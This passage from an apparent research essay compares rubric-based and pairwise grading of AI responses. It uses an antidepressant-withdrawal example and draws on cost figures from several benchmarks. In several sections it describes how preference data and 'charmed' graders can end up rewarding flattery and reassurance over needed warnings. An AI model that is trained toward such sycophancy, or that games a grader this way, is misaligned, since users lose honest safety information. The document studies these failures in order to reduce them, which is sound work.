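Criteria derived from people's preferences reward whatever those preferences favor, which is often flattery. The *OpenRubrics* filter could make this worse by removing criteria that would expose a bad preference. Suppose people preferred Response A, which affirms the user's decision, to Response B, which warns about withdrawal. The filter would discard a rubric that requires the warning, because that rubric would lead the grader to choose B. It would keep a rubric that rewards affirming the decision.

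Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may carry biases from the data, particularly on subjective or cultural matters. Two preference reward models, rather than people, ranked the responses to their medical and science prompts. They report no results for the safety sections of the benchmarks they used.

The bank of criteria in *Support Vector Rubrics* illustrates what can be learned from such data. Its most heavily weighted criteria for chat include using an encouraging tone with a frustrated user and inviting the user to continue the conversation. Both can be good conduct, and neither is flattery, but they would also reward an assistant for being pleasant and keeping people talking. Only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concern safety, and the bank has no criterion for asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request.

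On RewardBench 2's safety examples, the learned criteria lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 83.3% without criteria to 72.4%. The same model scored 94.8% under the Open Rubric System, though the two studies ran the benchmark differently. On RubricBench's small set of safety pairs, the learned criteria raised accuracy from 60.0% to 83.8%, still below the 92.5% achieved with human criteria.

The Open Rubric System probably did better partly because experts wrote the first version of its meta-rubric. An automatic search then revised the meta-rubric to agree more often with human labels on about 2,000 pairs, so human preferences influenced it too. The search raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 85.4% to 90.7%, but if the labellers favoured flattery, it could also have made the system more likely to reward it.

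A developer can at least delete the bad criteria. For conduct, it would probably be safer still to use preference data only to suggest additions to a human-written list.

### Choosing criteria after reading the responses

A grader that has read both responses may pick a favourite and then write criteria that justify it. Jia and colleagues accept that their grader may form such hidden preferences, but they think listing the differences first reduces the risk.

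In their own tests, the grader was more accurate when it saw the responses before writing criteria. On RewardBench 2, accuracy was 86.2% when the grader wrote criteria from the prompt alone, 88.9% when it saw both responses, and 90.7% when it also listed their differences first. On a set of Chinese conversations with users' votes, the figures were 75.5%, 80.6% and 82.3%. But accuracy here means agreement with people's preferences, so a grader that liked the same charming answers as the voters and invented reasons afterwards would also score higher.

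The antidepressant question shows how this could happen. Suppose a grader compares Responses A and B using the three positive criteria from the earlier rubric, then adds a fourth because it notices that A is more reassuring. The table gives the scores from B's side, with two possible sets of weights.

| Criterion | B's score against A | Careful grader's weight | Charmed grader's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
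| Warns about stopping abruptly | +2 | 5 | 2 |
| Respects the user's right to decide | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Asks about the prescriber | +2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reassures the user | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| Weighted average | | 0.82 | −0.67 |

The careful grader chooses B and the charmed one chooses A, although they agree on every criterion and every score. A reader can see from the written record that the charmed grader valued reassurance more than the warning, but can't tell from a single pair whether that was a considered view or an excuse. To test this, the evaluator could rewrite Response A in a colder tone without changing its content and ask the grader for new criteria. If the grader then gives the warning more weight, it was probably adjusting its standards to suit the answer it liked.

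Criteria based on differences also miss faults that both responses share. If Response A were compared with another answer that left out the withdrawal risk, the grader might compare only their warmth and layout. The winner would still be a bad answer, and the comparison would not reveal it. A grader who checked each response separately against a fixed criterion requiring the warning would catch the omission in both.

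The evaluator could also fix the weights of the three original criteria at 5, 3 and 2 and let the grader add others. Response A could then win only if the weight on reassurance exceeded 5.5, which is more than the weight on the warning. Limiting each added criterion to 2 points would prevent that, but would also limit the penalty for a serious unforeseen fault.

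## What each format costs

An evaluator pays to write a standard, to judge responses against it, and to repeat some of that work when the models or the values change. Writing accounts for more of the cost in rubric grading, and judging for more of it in pairwise comparison, so which is cheaper depends on how many responses there are to judge and how long the standard stays in use.

### Writing the standard

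*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* calls the cost of having experts write criteria "prohibitive" and says this is why researchers began to automate the work. HealthBench's 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, or about 185 each. The cost of a single rubric is harder to determine because projects tend to report the number of experts or the total hours.

For *ProfBench* (2025), a test of professional tasks, each expert spent about 10 to 20 hours on a task. That time included writing the prompt and 15 to 60 criteria, then marking three responses on every criterion with a short justification. Reviewers flagged 41.4% of the criteria for improvement at some stage, so revision probably took up a good part of those hours.

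Pay is less well documented. *MoReBench* paid its moral philosophers "well above local minimum wage standards" but doesn't give the amount, so outsiders can't calculate what its 23,018 criteria cost. The six experts who wrote the rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026) were colleagues of the researchers and received no outside payment, so their work has no published price either.

The data company Snorkel AI typically paid the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, who judged documents and did not write rubrics, $100 to $150 an hour. At that rate, 10 to 20 hours would cost $1,000 to $3,000 per task. This estimate is rough because it combines one project's pay with another's hours and covers more than writing criteria.

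One way to save money is to have a model copy an expert's approach. For *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a senior auditor wrote example rubrics for the core areas of an audit, a model extended them to the other tasks, and accountants revised the rubrics after trying them on several models' work. The auditors spent a little over 1,100 hours on the whole benchmark, including the tasks and reference answers, so we don't know how long the rubrics took. When rubrics grade conduct, human revision is probably the worst step to economise on, because model-written criteria often leave out what people care about.

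A pairwise comparison can start from a one-line instruction, which takes almost no effort to write. But an evaluator who wants more than the graders' own tastes has to write a principle or a constitution, or spend time choosing and briefing the graders. The advantage is that one principle or constitution can cover every prompt.

### Paying people to judge

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 4.73 minutes to score a document with a rubric and 1.92 minutes to compare two documents. The table uses these medians to estimate how long it would take to judge every response to one prompt.

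| Responses | Rubric scores | Time | Comparisons of every pair | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 14.2 minutes | 3 | 5.8 minutes |
| 6 | 6 | 28.4 minutes | 15 | 28.8 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 47.3 minutes | 45 | 86.4 minutes |

Comparing every pair of n responses takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so the work grows much faster than it does with a rubric. If a rubric score takes r minutes and a comparison takes c minutes, the two methods take equally long when

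n = 1 + 2r/c

With the lawyers' times, the break-even point is 5.9 responses, so comparing every pair is quicker for up to five responses and the rubric is quicker for six or more.

An evaluator can compare only some of the pairs. If each response appears in four comparisons, ten responses need 20 comparisons, which take 38.4 minutes. That is 3.84 minutes per response, compared with 4.73 for a rubric score, and pairwise comparison stays quicker however many responses there are. With five comparisons per response, it takes 4.8 minutes per response, so the rubric is slightly quicker. Using fewer comparisons also makes the ranking less reliable, since a single lawyer favoured the better document only about two times in three.

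These figures don't include the time spent writing the rubrics, which already existed. If a rubric took three hours to write, comparing every pair would be quicker than rubric grading for up to 16 responses. For 17, each method would take about 260 minutes.

The medians also understate the hours an evaluator should plan for. Yang and colleagues recorded 242 hours for about 3,000 judgements, after leaving out 56 that took more than 30 minutes. That is a mean of 4.8 minutes per judgement, while the average of the two medians is 3.3, because a few slow judgements add a lot to the total.

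Comparisons may also have been quicker in this study than they would be elsewhere, because by the third comparison on a task, a lawyer had already seen both documents. A lawyer judging only one pair would have to read two new ones. Yang and colleagues add that some of the time saved may come from shortcuts, such as favouring the longer document.

At Snorkel's rates, a median comparison costs $3.20 to $4.80 and a median rubric score costs $7.90 to $11.80. The rubric score also gives the evaluator a verdict on each criterion to use later. Yang and colleagues value all their annotations at about $48,500, but that figure includes unpaid work by lawyers from two firms, which they counted at $1,000 an hour.

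Other kinds of material can take far longer to grade. In *Exposía* (2026), a study of academic writing, grading a student's research proposal against criteria took one to two hours, and grading a student's review of another proposal took 20 to 40 minutes. Short answers about conduct should be much quicker, but the ratio of grading time to comparison time may also change. If a grader needs 60 seconds to mark a response on the antidepressant rubric's four criteria and 45 seconds to compare two responses, comparing every pair is quicker than grading each response only when there are three or fewer responses.

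### Paying models to judge

Model graders cost much less, and the more expensive ones don't reliably judge better. To choose a grader, *MoReBench* tested many models on 7,176 verdicts, each about one response and one criterion. It calculated macro-F1 separately for three answering models and two kinds of dilemma, then ranked the graders by the lowest of these five scores. The table shows some of the results, with costs at September 2025 prices.

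| Grader | Lowest macro-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 77.5 | $156.12 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 76.3 | $1.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 76.1 | $3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no reasoning | 74.9 | $37.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | $259.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 74.0 | $170.03 |

GPT-5 cost about 80 times as much as GPT-oss-120b and scored about one point higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost the most and did worse than several cheap models. Reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4 more than four times as expensive and slightly less accurate. These models and prices are now old, but an evaluator can test current models the same way before paying for the most expensive one.

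The cost also depends on how many criteria the grader marks in each call. The grading prompt in *MoReBench* covers a single criterion, so the grader rereads the response for each one. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text. Suppose a dilemma and a response total 1,500 tokens and each of 23 criteria adds 30. Marking the criteria in separate calls takes 23 × 1,530 = 35,190 input tokens, while marking them in one call takes 1,500 + 23 × 30 = 2,190, about a sixteenth as many. A grader that reasons before answering also has to reason about the response again in every call. Some providers discount repeated text, which narrows the gap.

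Mahmoud and colleagues had their graders mark a whole rubric in one call. When they tried marking each medical criterion in a separate call, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. On this evidence, separate calls are usually not worth the extra expense. They may still be worthwhile for a few serious criteria, such as a veto on responses that encourage self-harm, where the grader's good overall impression of a response could sway the verdict.

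In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of long research reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 2,304 reports for $629.11, or about 27 cents each. A sample of 12 reports had an average of 308 criteria. If that is typical, each verdict cost less than a tenth of a cent, compared with 3.6 cents for the same model on *MoReBench*. Marking many criteria together probably explains most of the difference.

How the grader applies the rubric also affects whether comparisons require less reading. Comparing every pair of ten responses in both orders takes 90 calls with two responses in each, so the grader reads 180 responses, counting repeats. Scoring the same ten responses with a 23-criterion rubric requires 230 readings if the grader marks each criterion separately, but only 10 if it marks them all together. EigenBench made around 30,000 comparisons for each constitution, which would be impractical with human graders.

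People still have to check a model's verdicts, which adds to the cost. For *MoReBench*, two experts independently marked all 7,176 cases. For *DRBench Pro*, ten PhD-level annotators marked 3,695 cases, with two people on each case and a third to settle disagreements. The experts' time almost certainly cost more than the $1.91 for GPT-oss-120b.

### Why cheap graders are tempting in training

Training takes far more grading than a benchmark does. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy went through 12,519 prompts five times and wrote 16 responses to each prompt every time. That makes about a million responses to grade, each on roughly 26 criteria.

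At the *MoReBench* prices, which are for one criterion per call, grading them would cost about $565,000 with GPT-5 and $6,900 with GPT-oss-120b. Grading all of a rubric's criteria in one call would reduce both figures considerably, but a developer would still notice the difference between them. A developer who tries several versions of a rubric also pays for each run.

GPT-oss-120b was good value for *MoReBench*, but Mahmoud and colleagues describe it as substantially more expensive than GPT-4o-mini, their weak grader. They say this is partly why developers still often train with weak, cheap graders. A cheaper grader doesn't always save money, though, since the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini stopped improving about halfway through training.

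A developer could train with a cheap grader and use better ones for occasional checks. Mahmoud and colleagues used their three-model panel to check 300 prompts every 25 steps, or about 17,000 gradings over 475 steps. That is less than 2% of the number needed for training, but they still call these checks expensive. The checks would not improve the reward itself, but the developer could use them to decide when to stop training.

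With a preference reward model, the developer pays for the comparisons before training. At the median time and Snorkel's rates, 10,000 comparisons by lawyers would cost $32,000 to $48,000. Less specialised graders would presumably cost less. The developer can use the resulting reward model in many runs, but will need new comparisons and more training if the standard changes.

### Doing it again

Rubric grading is cheapest when a new model answers prompts that already have criteria, because the evaluator pays only for grading. Grading a new model's answers to the 500 public dilemmas in *MoReBench* on all 11,450 criteria would cost about $3 with GPT-oss-120b or $249 with GPT-5, at 2025 prices.

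Pairwise comparison requires judging a new response against old ones. If a lawyer has already ranked ten responses to a prompt, comparing an eleventh with all of them takes 19.2 minutes, and comparing it with four takes 7.7. Scoring it with a rubric takes 4.7 minutes. The earlier comparisons remain useful because they establish the strengths of the responses the new one is compared with.

Pairwise comparison takes less work when an evaluator adds new prompts, if the rubrics are specific to each prompt. One criterion in the *MoReBench* rubric about the Himalayan expedition is "Identifies that Alex is the strongest climber", which is useless for any other dilemma. An evaluator who adds 100 prompts needs 100 new rubrics, but can use the same pairwise instruction to choose the more honest and caring response for all of them.

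General criteria, such as HealthBench's consensus criteria, can also be reused on new prompts, but the grader has to interpret more. A sensible compromise is to reuse a general list and pay experts to add a few criteria, such as the warning about withdrawal, only for prompts that need them.

A rubric may stop distinguishing between models even on the same prompts, because every current model may meet a criterion that separated last year's models. The evaluator then has to pay for harder criteria, and for grading the older models on them if the scores need to stay comparable.

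Itemised verdicts are most valuable when the evaluator's values change. The table shows what each change would require.

| Change | Rubric with stored verdicts | Holistic comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty should count for more | Recalculate the scores | Judge the pairs again |
| Flattery should now lose points, whatever the prompt | Write one criterion and mark every response on it | Judge the pairs again |
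| Each prompt needs a new warning | Write one criterion per prompt and mark the responses | Judge the pairs again |

Suppose an evaluator has ten responses to each of 100 prompts and decides that respect for the user's choices should count for more. If the rubric already covers respect, the evaluator can change the points in a few minutes without any new grading. Adding a new general criterion against flattery would require 1,000 new verdicts, which would cost about 27 cents with GPT-oss-120b or $22 with GPT-5 at the *MoReBench* prices.

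Holistic comparisons don't record how much respect or flattery counted towards each verdict, so nobody can adjust the old verdicts when the standard changes. Having lawyers judge all 4,500 pairs again would take 144 hours at the median time per pair and cost $18,000 at $125 an hour. Comparing fewer pairs or using a model could reduce that, but the evaluator would still have to collect new judgements after every change.
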